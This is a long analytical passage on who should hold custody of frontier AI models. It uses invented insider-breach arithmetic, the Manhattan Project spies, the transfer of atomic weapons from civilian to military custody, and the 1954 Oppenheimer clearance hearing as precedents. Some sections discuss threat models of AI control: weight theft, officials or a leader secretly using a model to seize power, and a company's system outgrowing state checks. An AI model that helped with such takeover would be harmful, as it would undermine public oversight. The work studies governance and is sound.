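In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, also described a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access from open politics to national security. It called for shared, accountable standards for access because the labs had been setting their own case by case.

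### Thierer's libertarian version

Adam Thierer objects to government control of AI in almost any form. His essay, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He counts government shareholdings and profit-sharing "partnerships" as soft nationalization, and expects such control to weaken competition, encourage cronyism, make American companies less competitive abroad and threaten free speech.

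The last of these is closest to the relocation objection. The officials he fears use lawful powers, sometimes openly, to help their friends and punish their critics, perhaps without stealing or hiding anything. He points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. With a similar stake in an AI company, officials could pressure it over what its models tell people. He also accuses the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission of threatening broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war.

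Thierer thinks control also corrupts well-meaning regulators. He cites Alfred Kahn, an economist who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1970s and concluded that it served the airlines so faithfully that the only remedy was to abolish it. An agency responsible for the health of a few AI companies might also come to protect them, and could then be slow to expose an insider at one.

Leicht and Thierer agree about government ownership. In ChinaTalk's interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht argued that offering the government shares in AI companies would backfire. But they disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Leicht thinks that without restrictions, hostile or careless people will eventually get models capable of serious attacks. Thierer wants to rely on a market with many competing models, along with broad taxes and general regulations.

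His argument is strongest against government ownership. It barely addresses the problem that the clearance system is meant to solve, because he doesn't discuss how a company should stop a spy from copying its weights. It also depends on a market with many suppliers, and if training keeps getting more expensive, there may be only a few frontier labs to choose from.

### A worked example with invented numbers

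Some arithmetic shows how adding officials can cancel out the benefit of vetting. Suppose that *n* people have access to a model, and that each independently has the same probability *p* of committing a serious breach in a given year. The chance that one person commits no breach is 1 − *p*, so the chance that nobody commits one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

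| Invented arrangement | People with access | Yearly probability for each person | Chance of at least one breach in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab with ordinary security | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| The same lab after vetting and limits on access | 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 1.0% |
| The reformed lab plus 2,000 officials and contractors | 2,200 | 1 in 20,000 | 10.4% |

Most of the improvement in the second row comes from limiting access, which alone would reduce the risk to 2 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for vetting alone. In the third row, everyone has passed the same vetting, but there are so many more people that the risk is slightly higher than at the start.

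The risk depends on how many officials the government adds. Adding 1,800 would make it the same as in the original lab, while adding 100 would make it about 1.5 per cent. A government that kept its own team very small could therefore take custody and still leave the model much safer than before. Better vetting would also help. If it cut each person's probability to 1 in 100,000, the risk would be 2.2 per cent even with 2,200 people.

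The formula unrealistically treats everyone's breach as equally harmful. If the project in the third row gets a commander with a 1 in 100 chance of misusing it, the total risk rises only from 10.4 to 11.3 per cent. But the commander might use the whole system to take over the country, which would be far more harmful than a contractor leaking a document. A better calculation would multiply each person's probability of a breach by the harm that person could do, but nobody has reliable figures for either.

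The formula also ignores collusion. Suppose two people must approve every use of the model. If each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of going bad in a given year and they act independently, the chance that both do so in the same year is 1 in 400 million. But if one is the other's boss and can order him to approve, the chance is close to 1 in 20,000. For colleagues who share a grievance or a political cause, the chance would be somewhere in between.

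The formula's most serious omission is a leader who doesn't need to break a rule. A president can rewrite an executive order, and an agency head can decide who is allowed into a compartment. If such a leader uses a model for his own ends after changing the rules to permit it, the formula doesn't count this as a breach. Vetting doesn't help, since the President never goes through it.

### Replies to the objection

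Supporters of custody say that officials, unlike company heads, face elections, courts and criminal law. These checks matter a good deal for ordinary officials, who can lose their jobs or go to prison, but they matter less when the abuse is secret, because voters can't punish what they don't know about. In *Secrecy Surrogates*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks writes that scholars have long criticised the executive's near total control over secret information. The executive can use secrecy to conceal bad decisions and unlawful acts, such as spying on political enemies. Deeks also writes that the whistleblowing process seldom works as intended.

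Criminal law is also weakest against the most senior officials. Federal prosecutors work for the executive branch, and the President can pardon federal crimes. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for acts within their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. This reply can be tested against past cases of officials misusing state powers, which include evidence of who discovered the abuse, how long that took and whether anyone was punished. Clearance revocations offer evidence on whether leaders use security rules against their critics.

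A second reply is that company heads face even fewer checks. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, makes this argument from the left. He wants the public to take the AI companies from their owners, whom he calls oligarchs, and he complains that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state. If they are, private ownership offers less protection from government abuse than Thierer hopes, because the companies and the security agencies may be on the same side.

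But the government is one large check on a company head. *Control Plane* quotes a 2024 podcast in which the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that Microsoft's chief executive could have his engineers find flaws in Windows and break into the President's computer. Aschenbrenner replied, "They'd be shut down." That is probably true today, and it is a reason to have different organisations control the model and the police. An official who misused a state project would belong to the organisation that is supposed to stop him.

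Public command would look much more attractive if a company got a system powerful enough to defeat the government, because nobody could then shut it down. The choice therefore depends on when a model becomes that powerful and whether anyone would notice in time. History can't settle this, though the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon can show how much a company can resist while the state is still stronger.

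The third reply is that several labs give thieves several targets, and a spy needs to succeed at only one. On the same invented numbers, five labs with 1,000 people each and ordinary security would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one breach in a year. If they merged into one project with 1,000 vetted researchers and 2,000 vetted officials, the chance would fall to about 14 per cent, so on these figures the merger clearly protects better against theft.

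Secret use, however, is a greater risk with a single project. If someone takes control of one lab's best model, four other labs still have the skill to notice and the systems to resist, but nobody does if he takes control of the only project. People who mainly fear China will tend to prefer a single well-guarded project, and people who mainly fear a coup will prefer several. A possible compromise is for the government to protect several labs to the same standard. Forethought sees no reason in principle why it couldn't, but admits that it has no special expertise in security. The thefts from the NSA and CIA can help show whether state agencies protect secrets as well as this reply requires.

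None of the historical cases can test the claim that AI will replace the people who might refuse. The government needed people to build and guard its atomic weapons and to run its surveillance programmes. If AI removes that need, a reassuring historical record will make both officials and company heads look safer than they are.

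## Custody of the atomic bomb, 1942 to 1967

Supporters of a government AI project often cite the atomic bomb as a precedent. The US Army took over atomic research in 1942 and had a working bomb three years later. Congress then gave the weapons to a civilian agency, and over the next two decades presidents returned them to the armed forces. The wartime project is a test of how well strict security prevents theft. The later dispute was about the people in charge, and whether civilians could keep physical custody of a weapon that officers wanted ready at all times.

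### Security inside the Manhattan Project

From June 1940, before the Army became involved, the government committee in charge of uranium research had to clear all its employees and restrict what each group knew, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Its leaders turned to the Army partly because they thought it could best enforce a foolproof security system. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, gradually brought security under his own control, eventually with a dedicated counterintelligence force and eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena.

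According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the FBI checked workers for criminal records and suspicious links to Axis sympathisers. Army agents investigated further anyone whose file seemed doubtful, especially scientists who had recently arrived from abroad. But skilled people were scarce, so the project's leaders weighed the risk each person posed against what he could contribute. Groves later said that "speed of accomplishment was paramount."

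In July 1943 Groves ordered a clearance for J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, although an Army investigator had just reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Groves was right about Oppenheimer's value, and the bomb worked. (The government withdrew the clearance in 1954.) Still, the project's vetters only advised Groves, its commander, who could overrule them whenever he thought the work required it.

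Compartmentalization was weakest at Los Alamos, where the secrets were most valuable. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Groves first planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, but Oppenheimer insisted that they needed to talk freely to each other. Oppenheimer largely got his way, because people working on one part of the bomb needed to know about the others. A frontier AI lab has the same difficulty if its researchers need to understand the whole training process to improve any part of it.

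### The spies who got through

Soviet intelligence called the American project Enormoz, meaning "enormous". According to the Department of Energy, the FBI and Army agents foiled many early Soviet attempts to recruit sources. At least four insiders still passed secrets to the Soviets.

| Insider | What vetting found or missed | What he passed on | How he was discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team | British security had reports of his communist past but cleared him, and the Americans relied on that clearance | Work on separating uranium, then a detailed description of the plutonium bomb | Decoded Soviet telegrams pointed to him in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950 |
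| Theodore Hall, a physicist who joined at 18 | Nothing in his background kept him out, and he approached the Soviets only after he had started work | Information on implosion, the method that set off the plutonium bomb | Telegrams identified him by 1950, but prosecutors never charged him and the public learned his name only in the 1990s |
| David Greenglass, an Army machinist | Investigators missed his past in the Young Communist League | Sketches of parts for the explosive lenses that compressed the plutonium | A courier he shared with Fuchs led the FBI to him in June 1950 |
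| George Koval, an Iowa-born soldier trained by Soviet military intelligence | Investigators missed the eight years he had spent in the Soviet Union | Reports on the production of materials for the bomb, including polonium for its trigger | The FBI pieced together his history in the 1950s, after he had left the country, and Russia honoured him publicly in 2007 |

A better background check would probably have stopped Greenglass and Koval. The Fuchs case was a failure of judgement, since British files contained a warning and officials accepted the risk. An investigator would probably have found nothing on Hall, who was a teenager with almost no past to investigate. He later said he had feared an American monopoly of the bomb, a view he formed after joining the project.

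Dividing the work among small groups didn't stop the spies either. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all worked at Los Alamos, where information moved most freely. Koval monitored radiation, so he had good reason to visit buildings that were closed to most other workers. Every secret site needs people like him, such as safety inspectors, repair staff and computer administrators, and dividing the work does little to limit what they see.

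None of the four was caught during the war. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that the project's official history, compiled soon afterward, records more than 1,500 leak investigations. Most leaks resulted from carelessness. On one page, which the Federation later got the government to release, the historians claimed that quick action had prevented spies from passing "any substantial amount" of information. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that closely followed the American plutonium design.

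Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Known spies were a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of people the project employed, but a few in the right jobs were enough to give away the design. Security may well have kept out many others, and it helped keep the bomb from Germany and Japan, which was its main purpose. Codebreakers exposed the most important spies years after they had passed on the secrets, and this delay is perhaps the most worrying part for anyone who wants to copy the regime for AI.

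### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war, Congress had to decide who would own the bomb. The War Department proposed the May-Johnson bill, which would have created a part-time board with two full-time jobs beneath it, all open to serving officers. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how Groves and the government's chief scientific advisers told Congress that the new body needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse.

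Many of the project's scientists disagreed. They had disliked working under Groves's rules, and they thought science needed a free exchange of ideas. According to EBSCO, President Truman had asked for quick passage of the bill but quietly dropped it as the criticism grew.

Senator Brien McMahon proposed the rival bill and at first wanted to exclude the military entirely. Groves persuaded another senator, Arthur Vandenberg, to propose a military liaison body, the Nuclear Museum writes. Time reported that the House wanted to reserve one of the commission's five seats for the military but backed down in negotiations with the Senate. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. By then both camps had accepted a government monopoly, so they were arguing over which officials should run it.

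The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five full-time civilians who took over the weapons, the materials and the plants. A Military Liaison Committee told the commission what the armed forces needed and followed its weapons work. The Act also gave Congress a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, its own expert staff and the power to draft legislation.

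Its members had unusual access for outsiders. Vandenberg had warned against leaving "a single closed door" to the liaison committee or Congress, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), an originally top secret account by the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

This Act also created the category of Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication would do no harm. Such data was secret from its creation, so even a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would have produced a state secret.

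News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while the Senate was working on the bill and strengthened the case for strict secrecy. The resulting Act required the FBI to report on the character, associations and loyalty of everyone the commission employed. According to Y-12 (2014), a history from the Oak Ridge weapons plant, an intelligence officer under Groves had proposed a standard questionnaire for this purpose, and versions of it remained in use for decades.

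The Act gave the commission custody of the bombs, but *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, points out that the Act didn't specify who could order their use. Truman had already reserved that decision for himself after the bombing of Nagasaki. The Act also allowed the President, without anyone's consent, to order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it.

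### Truman keeps the bombs in civilian hands

The Army handed the stockpile over to the Atomic Energy Commission in the last weeks of 1946. In April 1947 Truman was shocked to learn that the country had only about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent teams to assemble them. The written report left the number blank, so David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, told him in person. Secrecy had kept the president from knowing how few bombs he had, though only he could order their use.

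The armed services soon asked for the bombs back. They defined custody as counting, guarding, inspecting and repairing the weapons, and making them available for training and research. They did not claim the right to decide when to use them. But while civilians held the weapons, an officer who wanted to use a bomb without orders would first have had to get it from another organisation.

The military argued that a weapon shouldn't have "two masters". It said that crews needed to handle the bombs regularly if they were to rely on them in battle, and that a divided system might fail in an emergency through confusion. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. He also thought scientists had to keep inspecting them to learn how to improve them.

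The Soviet blockade of Berlin, which began in June 1948, made the question of custody urgent. Truman sent bombers to Europe, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July, Defense Secretary James Forrestal, Lilienthal and their colleagues argued their cases to him in a meeting scheduled for 15 minutes.

Lilienthal's notes, published in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President July 21 1948* (1948), describe Truman as worn and grim. Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, complained that 98 per cent of atomic spending went to weapons, which made no sense if "we aren't going to use them". Lilienthal thought this could not have reassured a president who was wondering whether to trust the military with the bomb. Lilienthal was not a neutral witness, but a note from the defence side, the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody*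 (1948), also records Truman saying that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he meant to keep it.

Truman refused the transfer and announced three days later that custody of atomic weapons was a proper function of the civil authorities. This was the high point of civilian control, and it depended on the President's views. The commission could argue with the generals but could not have refused an order from him. According to Forrestal, Truman also said he might reconsider the matter after the November election.

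### How the armed forces got the weapons

While the services waited, they trained people to take over. By 1950 military personnel did most of the work, according to the Pentagon history. At one storage site, code-named Baker, the commission had 11 employees and the military had about 500. The commission was legally in charge of the bombs, but it didn't have enough staff to look after them alone and had no plan to hire more.

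Bombs of this period came in two parts. The casing held the explosives and electronics, and crews had to insert a separate capsule of nuclear material before the bomb could produce a nuclear explosion. In 1950, after the Korean War began, the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked to store casings in Britain, which would save scarce transport aircraft and allow a faster first strike. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed to make the request to Truman itself, and he approved it the next day. The capsules stayed in the United States under the commission's control, so the armed forces still couldn't use a bomb without the commission's capsules.

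In 1951 the Joint Chiefs asked Truman for a small number of capsules. The commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, found out and telephoned the White House, but by the time he saw Truman on 6 April, Truman had already decided to approve the transfer. The capsules went to Guam in late June. The decision gave the military complete weapons for the first time outside training and manoeuvres. The civilian commission that was supposed to guard them had almost no say in it, and at least one commissioner had come to regard its custody as "an empty concept".

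In September 1952, President Truman accepted that the Defense Department should hold the weapons kept overseas and as many at home as it needed to be ready for war. President Eisenhower went further in 1953, letting the services match their casings with capsules at bases where the United States needed no other country's permission. In December 1954 he approved spreading weapons among operational bases at home and abroad. The Joint Chiefs expected to use much of their stockpile in the first few days of a war, and feared that a Soviet attack could destroy weapons concentrated in a few depots.

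Eisenhower made an exception in 1955 for bombs of more than 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The commission sent civilian custodians to live at military bases, where they kept the capsules for these bombs in locked structures. Nobody could insert a capsule unless a custodian was present and consented. This arrangement comes closest of any in this history to what supporters of divided control want for AI, because a person from another organisation had to agree on the spot.

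It lasted about 17 months in that form. The services said that it slowed them down and that a civilian's presence aboard a warship could reveal to a spy that the ship carried atomic weapons. A practice alert in June 1955 had also exposed serious delays in transferring weapons. In April 1956 Eisenhower agreed that all finished weapons would pass to the military automatically if certain senior commanders declared a defence emergency. He also gave advance permission, in the same authorisation, to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States.

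The commission then let military officers act as its custodians, first on ships and aircraft and, from February 1957, at every base. The commander of a bomber base could therefore hold the largest bombs on behalf of the civilian commission that was supposed to keep them from him. He then filled both key-holder roles, which officially remained separate.

**The end of civilian custody, 1959 to 1967.** In 1959, with the commission's agreement, Eisenhower transferred all the weapons at military bases to the armed forces, which then held about 82 per cent of a stockpile that had grown to about 12,000 weapons. By 1966 the commission held about 6 per cent, at sites the military ran. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving up the rest, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

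A president could have stopped any of these transfers. The commission could object and sometimes negotiate conditions, and the State Department had a say over weapons on foreign soil. Congress could have changed the law, but none of the transfers required a vote. Each step had a sensible military reason, and the last was hardly worth opposing. An AI agency that holds the models but depends on the military to run and guard them could lose control of them in much the same way, without anyone deciding to abolish the agency.

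### The committee that was told

The Joint Committee knew far more than most of Congress, though it could not hold a bomb or veto a presidential order. The commission had to keep it fully and currently informed, and in 1954 Congress required the same of the Defense Department. Military agreements to share atomic information with allies had to go to the committee at least 30 days before they took effect. In 1958 Congress extended the wait to 60 days and gave itself the power to block an agreement by a vote of both houses.

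The committee used its position most forcefully over NATO. From 1957 the United States planned to keep warheads in Europe for allied forces, with American custodians holding them until war began. By early 1960, some allied squadrons each kept two aircraft on 15-minute alert. Defense officials said the United States kept custody as long as an unauthorised person would need force to get at a weapon. Chet Holifield, the committee's acting chairman, would accept roughly that standard for a plane on the ground, but not "after the wheels are up".

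Holifield led a tour of European bases in late 1960. His group found that NATO's supreme commander, an American general, had decided in January to put complete nuclear weapons on allied planes. The decision had taken effect in July, before anyone told the committee. In its report, the group accused the Defense and State Departments of defying the intent of the Atomic Energy Act and recommended fitting all the weapons in NATO Europe with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without a code.

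The report came out as John Kennedy was taking office and reviewing nuclear policy. The Defense Department had won custody of the weapons, but the Pentagon history suggests that the report may have been the "decisive blow" that cost the department control of them. In 1965 President Johnson ordered the locks for American and allied weapons in continental Europe. Eighteen legislators with security clearances and a good staff had helped to change how these weapons worked.

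Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy still learned of the alert six months late, and largely because they went to look. Much of their work was secret, so voters could not easily judge whether they were overseeing the programme or had become too close to it. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, though some current plans for AI borrow from the 1946 Act that created it.

### Why nobody could use a bomb quietly

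No one is publicly known to have used an American nuclear weapon without authority. Civilian custody probably helped prevent it in the early years, but so did the design of the bombs. The military kept two assembly teams of 77 technicians each at Site Baker. A rogue officer would have needed many of these technicians, a capsule from the commission, and an aircraft and its crew. Later bombs came with the nuclear material sealed inside and could sit ready on a plane, so a handful of people might have been enough to use one. Coded locks replaced some of the protection that the commission's custodians and the large teams had provided.

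A nuclear explosion is also impossible to hide. Anyone who set one off without orders would have faced the rest of the government within hours, and one bomb would not have given him control of the country. The atomic record is therefore fairly reassuring about an officer who openly defies orders, but it has little bearing on an official who might need only a login to secretly use an AI model for his own ends.

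## The Oppenheimer hearing of 1954

Officials who guard a dangerous technology also decide who may advise the government about it. After J. Robert Oppenheimer left Los Alamos, he became perhaps the most influential scientific adviser on atomic weapons. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the bomb, revoked his security clearance. His opponents had good evidence that he had once lied to security officers, but some of them also wanted to stop him from advising the government.

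### His advice and his past

In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, a nuclear fusion weapon that could be far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and all eight members present advised against the programme on technical, strategic, political and moral grounds. In January 1950, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

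Oppenheimer kept making enemies. He argued for smaller battlefield weapons and better air defences, and the Air Force saw both as threats to its long-range bombers. He also wanted less secrecy, and in July 1953 he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that officials should tell the public roughly how many atomic weapons the country had and what they could do. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an unsigned history sympathetic to him, says that President Eisenhower at first liked the idea of greater candour. This horrified Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's adviser on atomic energy. Strauss also had a personal grudge, because at a congressional hearing in 1949 Oppenheimer had belittled his fears about exporting radioactive isotopes.

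Oppenheimer had many past ties to Communists that his enemies could use against him. He admitted that he had been a "fellow traveller" of the Communists until about 1942 and had given money through the party for several years. His wife, his brother and his sister-in-law had all been party members.

The most damaging episode began in early 1943, when Oppenheimer's friend Haakon Chevalier, who taught French literature at Berkeley, told him about a man who could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused but didn't report the approach until August. He then told an Army officer that there had been three approaches, and withheld Chevalier's name until General Groves ordered him to give it in December. He later said he had invented the story of three approaches to protect his friend.

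Little of this was new in 1953. The commission's five members, including Strauss, had reviewed the file in 1947 and unanimously cleared Oppenheimer. But in April 1953 Eisenhower issued a stricter rule, requiring that a person's employment be "clearly consistent with the interests of national security". Groves, who had ordered Oppenheimer's wartime clearance, testified in 1954 that he would not clear him under the new standard.

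### How Strauss managed the case

Strauss became the commission's chairman in July 1953. Four days later he took steps to start a new investigation of Oppenheimer, according to Physics Today's *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954). In November William Borden, who had run the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The FBI thought Borden had distorted many of the facts, but still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. Eisenhower's staff also worried that Senator Joseph McCarthy would accuse the administration of protecting Oppenheimer. On 3 December Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to classified information.

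Strauss showed Oppenheimer the charges on 21 December and discussed his possible resignation. Oppenheimer had less than a day to decide. He consulted his lawyers in an office that the FBI had bugged at Strauss's request, then refused, because resigning would have meant agreeing that he was unfit to serve. The formal letter from Kenneth Nichols, the commission's general manager, made 24 allegations, nearly all about Oppenheimer's left-wing associations and what he had told investigators about them. The last accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and of slowing its development.

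The three board members who heard the case were university president Gordon Gray, retired industrialist Thomas Morgan and chemist Ward Evans. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* says that Strauss picked them largely because he expected them to vote against restoring the clearance. Before the hearing, the board spent a week studying the files with Roger Robb, the trial lawyer the commission had hired. Oppenheimer's lawyers were not present.

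Robb got a top-secret clearance in eight days, but Lloyd Garrison, who led the defence, did not get one during the hearing. Nichols blamed Garrison, who had first decided against applying and changed his mind only in late March. But if the commission had handled his application as quickly as Robb's, Garrison would have been cleared before the hearing opened on 12 April.

Garrison asked for the papers on the 1947 clearance, and Nichols refused. During the hearing, Robb confronted witnesses with documents that officials had just declassified. Oppenheimer had to answer questions about conversations from eleven years earlier without knowing that Army officers had recorded them. His lawyers had to leave the room at least three times for security reasons.

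Strauss, meanwhile, knew what the defence was planning. In the first half of 1954, an FBI liaison officer brought him or Robb at least 273 reports from wiretaps. Strauss later wrote to the FBI that the surveillance had been "most helpful" because it warned the commission of Oppenheimer's next moves. He voted on the case as one of the five commissioners, and most of the others knew little about what he had done. Strauss misused the access his office gave him, so he counts as an insider at least as much as Oppenheimer does.

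The board heard 40 witnesses over nearly four weeks. On 27 May it voted 2 to 1 against Oppenheimer, with Evans dissenting. The defence then asked to argue the case in person before the commissioners. The commissioners refused and allowed only a written brief, according to Commissioner Joseph Campbell's statement, published by the Atomic Energy Commission (1954). On 12 June Nichols sent them his own recommendation, arguing that the 1943 story about three approaches was probably true and that Oppenheimer was lying in 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyers first read the recommendation after the commission had decided.

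Gray had repeatedly promised witnesses that their testimony would stay confidential. Garrison gave the charges and Oppenheimer's reply to the New York Times when the hearing began, and in June the commission published 992 pages of testimony. Harold Green, the commission lawyer who had drafted the charges, later resigned over the case. He wrote in 1977 that a bug had picked up Oppenheimer's lawyers saying that the transcript would ruin his image, and that Strauss published it to win over wavering commissioners. According to the Federation of American Scientists, two members of the Joint Committee objected that if the record was to be public, the hearing should have been too.

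On 29 June the Atomic Energy Commission voted 4 to 1 to deny Oppenheimer access to Restricted Data. His consulting contract, and the clearance that came with it, were due to expire the next day.

### Loyalty, character and policy advice

The people who judged Oppenheimer gave different reasons, even when they voted the same way.

| Who decided | Was he loyal? | Character and associations | Advice on the hydrogen bomb |
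|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Morgan, the board's majority | Yes | He disregarded security rules and was less than candid | Counted against him |
| Evans, dissenting on the board | Yes | His judgement had improved since 1947 | He did not hinder the bomb |
| Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell, for the commission | They made no finding of disloyalty | "Fundamental defects" of character and dangerous associations | They said it played no part |
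| Murray, concurring | No, because he disobeyed security rules | His associations broke those rules | Not a valid ground |
| Smyth, dissenting on the commission | Yes | One inexcusable lie, eleven years old | His record was "untarnished" |

The board found that Oppenheimer had an "unusual ability to keep to himself vital secrets" and hadn't openly opposed the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision. Yet Gray and Morgan held his attitude against him, because the project would have moved faster if he had "enthusiastically supported" it. Time's *A Matter of Character* quotes their complaint that he had used his influence on matters that were beyond technical judgement and "not necessarily related" to the country's strongest offensive military interests. That complaint was about his policy views, and someone could prefer air defence to bombers without putting any secret at risk.

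Scientists protested that the board had punished Oppenheimer for his opinions, and the commission's majority dropped that ground. The majority said that neither the commission nor the board had attached importance to his views in the 1949 debate. That may be true of the commission, but it's hard to reconcile with the board's report.

The Atomic Energy Commission instead based its decision on his character and listed six examples of alleged dishonesty, one of which still concerned the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer had testified that his committee was "surprisingly unanimous" in 1949, but he had not reported a letter in which Glenn Seaborg, an absent member, said he could not bring himself to oppose the programme.

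Thomas Murray defended dissent, but he was also the only commissioner to call Oppenheimer disloyal. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Murray (1954) wrote that "lack of enthusiasm is not a justiciable matter" and warned against creating a "crime of opinion". He argued that people in secret work showed loyalty by obeying the security rules, so Oppenheimer was disloyal because he kept up forbidden friendships, even if he disclosed no secrets.

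In his dissent in the same *Decision and Opinions*, the physicist Henry Smyth (1954) treated a clearance decision as a prediction about leaks. He called the security system "nothing to worship" and wrote that character and associations mattered only if they made a leak more likely. Investigators had followed Oppenheimer for much of eleven years, read his mail and listened to his telephone calls without finding that he had ever revealed a secret.

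This disagreement matters beyond Oppenheimer's case because it affects how easily an official can remove a critic. Under Smyth's test the official has to show some danger to secrets, while under Murray's any serious breach of the rules is enough. People who work under strict rules for decades will probably break a few. Murray's protection for dissent is therefore rather weak, because the official can cite a breach without mentioning the dissent.

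### Why the clearance was enough

Linder (2020), in *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)*, observes that Oppenheimer lost neither his life nor his liberty. A prosecutor would have had to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The commission declared that he had committed a crime in either 1943 or 1954, depending on which of his stories about Chevalier was false, but it never had to say which. According to *Time*, the board's majority held that "any doubts whatsoever" must count in favour of national security. Security clearance adjudicators apply much the same rule today.

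Strauss understood the advantages of a closed proceeding. When McCarthy considered investigating Oppenheimer in 1953, Strauss advised against it, partly because "some of the so-called evidence will not stand up". The Joint Committee also decided not to investigate, and its members recognised that the FBI had probably obtained much of the evidence illegally.

The clearance also affected far more than Oppenheimer's job at the commission, which had hardly used him since 1952. Commissioner Eugene Zuckert considered letting the contract lapse, but thought this wouldn't work because Los Alamos still sent Oppenheimer its most secret weapons reports and other agencies relied on the commission's clearance when they asked for his advice (Zuckert, 1954, *Decision and Opinions*). The chairman of a White House science committee had just written that Oppenheimer's counsel would be "of critical importance"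 to a new study. When the commission withdrew the clearance, it overrode the judgement of other parts of the government that still wanted his advice.

Oppenheimer remained free to criticise policy in public, but he no longer had access to the facts. He had written in his 1953 essay that lacking the facts silences people, because nobody responsible will offer an opinion in a field where "there is somebody else who knows the truth". He gave the example of Truman, who after leaving office had publicly doubted the evidence on Soviet atomic weapons.

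Truman had decided in 1950 to build the hydrogen bomb, and the United States had tested its first device in 1952, so the hearing came too late to affect that decision. Oppenheimer's removal mattered instead for later arguments about air defence, battlefield weapons and secrecy.

Oppenheimer kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which didn't require a clearance. Strauss, one of its trustees, even proposed re-electing him. An AI researcher whose lab required clearances could lose more. If officials withdrew her clearance after she had criticised a model's safety, she could lose both her job and access to the evidence for her criticism.

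### The 2022 order and the case against him

In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, vacated the commission's decision. Two of her predecessors had turned down requests to do so. Granholm (2022), in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, said that the commission had used "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". In her order, she found that the failures were serious enough to affect the proceeding's fairness. She did not restore Oppenheimer's clearance or decide whether he should have had one, because she thought her department could not judge the witnesses' credibility seventy years later.

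A fair board might still have ruled against him. His lie impeded an investigation into Soviet espionage at a laboratory that did turn out to have Soviet spies. Even Smyth called it inexcusable. The commission also accused him of telling an Army officer in 1943 that he did not know Rudy Lambert, a Communist Party official, although he had met Lambert at least half a dozen times. Smyth replied that this charge relied on a garbled transcript. But Oppenheimer was still seeing Chevalier in December 1953, which looks at best careless for a man with his access. Someone who admitted a similar lie today would probably have trouble getting a clearance, although adjudicators would have to consider how long ago it happened.

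Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* said the transcript contained ample evidence for the board's decision. The historian Barton Bernstein argued in 1990 that it was remarkable Oppenheimer had ever held a high-level clearance, and he later criticised Granholm's order for ignoring recent scholarship. The historian Gregg Herken concluded in 2002 that Oppenheimer had been a secret Communist Party member but not a spy. In 2009 three scholars of Soviet intelligence, working from notes on KGB files, found that Moscow had repeatedly tried and failed to recruit him.

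Others read the transcript differently. *The Oppenheimer Case*, a 1954 essay in Partisan Review, describes a change of mind about Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The essayist had thought it was wrongly motivated, but decided after reading the testimony that Oppenheimer's old politics had nothing to do with it and that a dominant faction had disliked his way of thinking.

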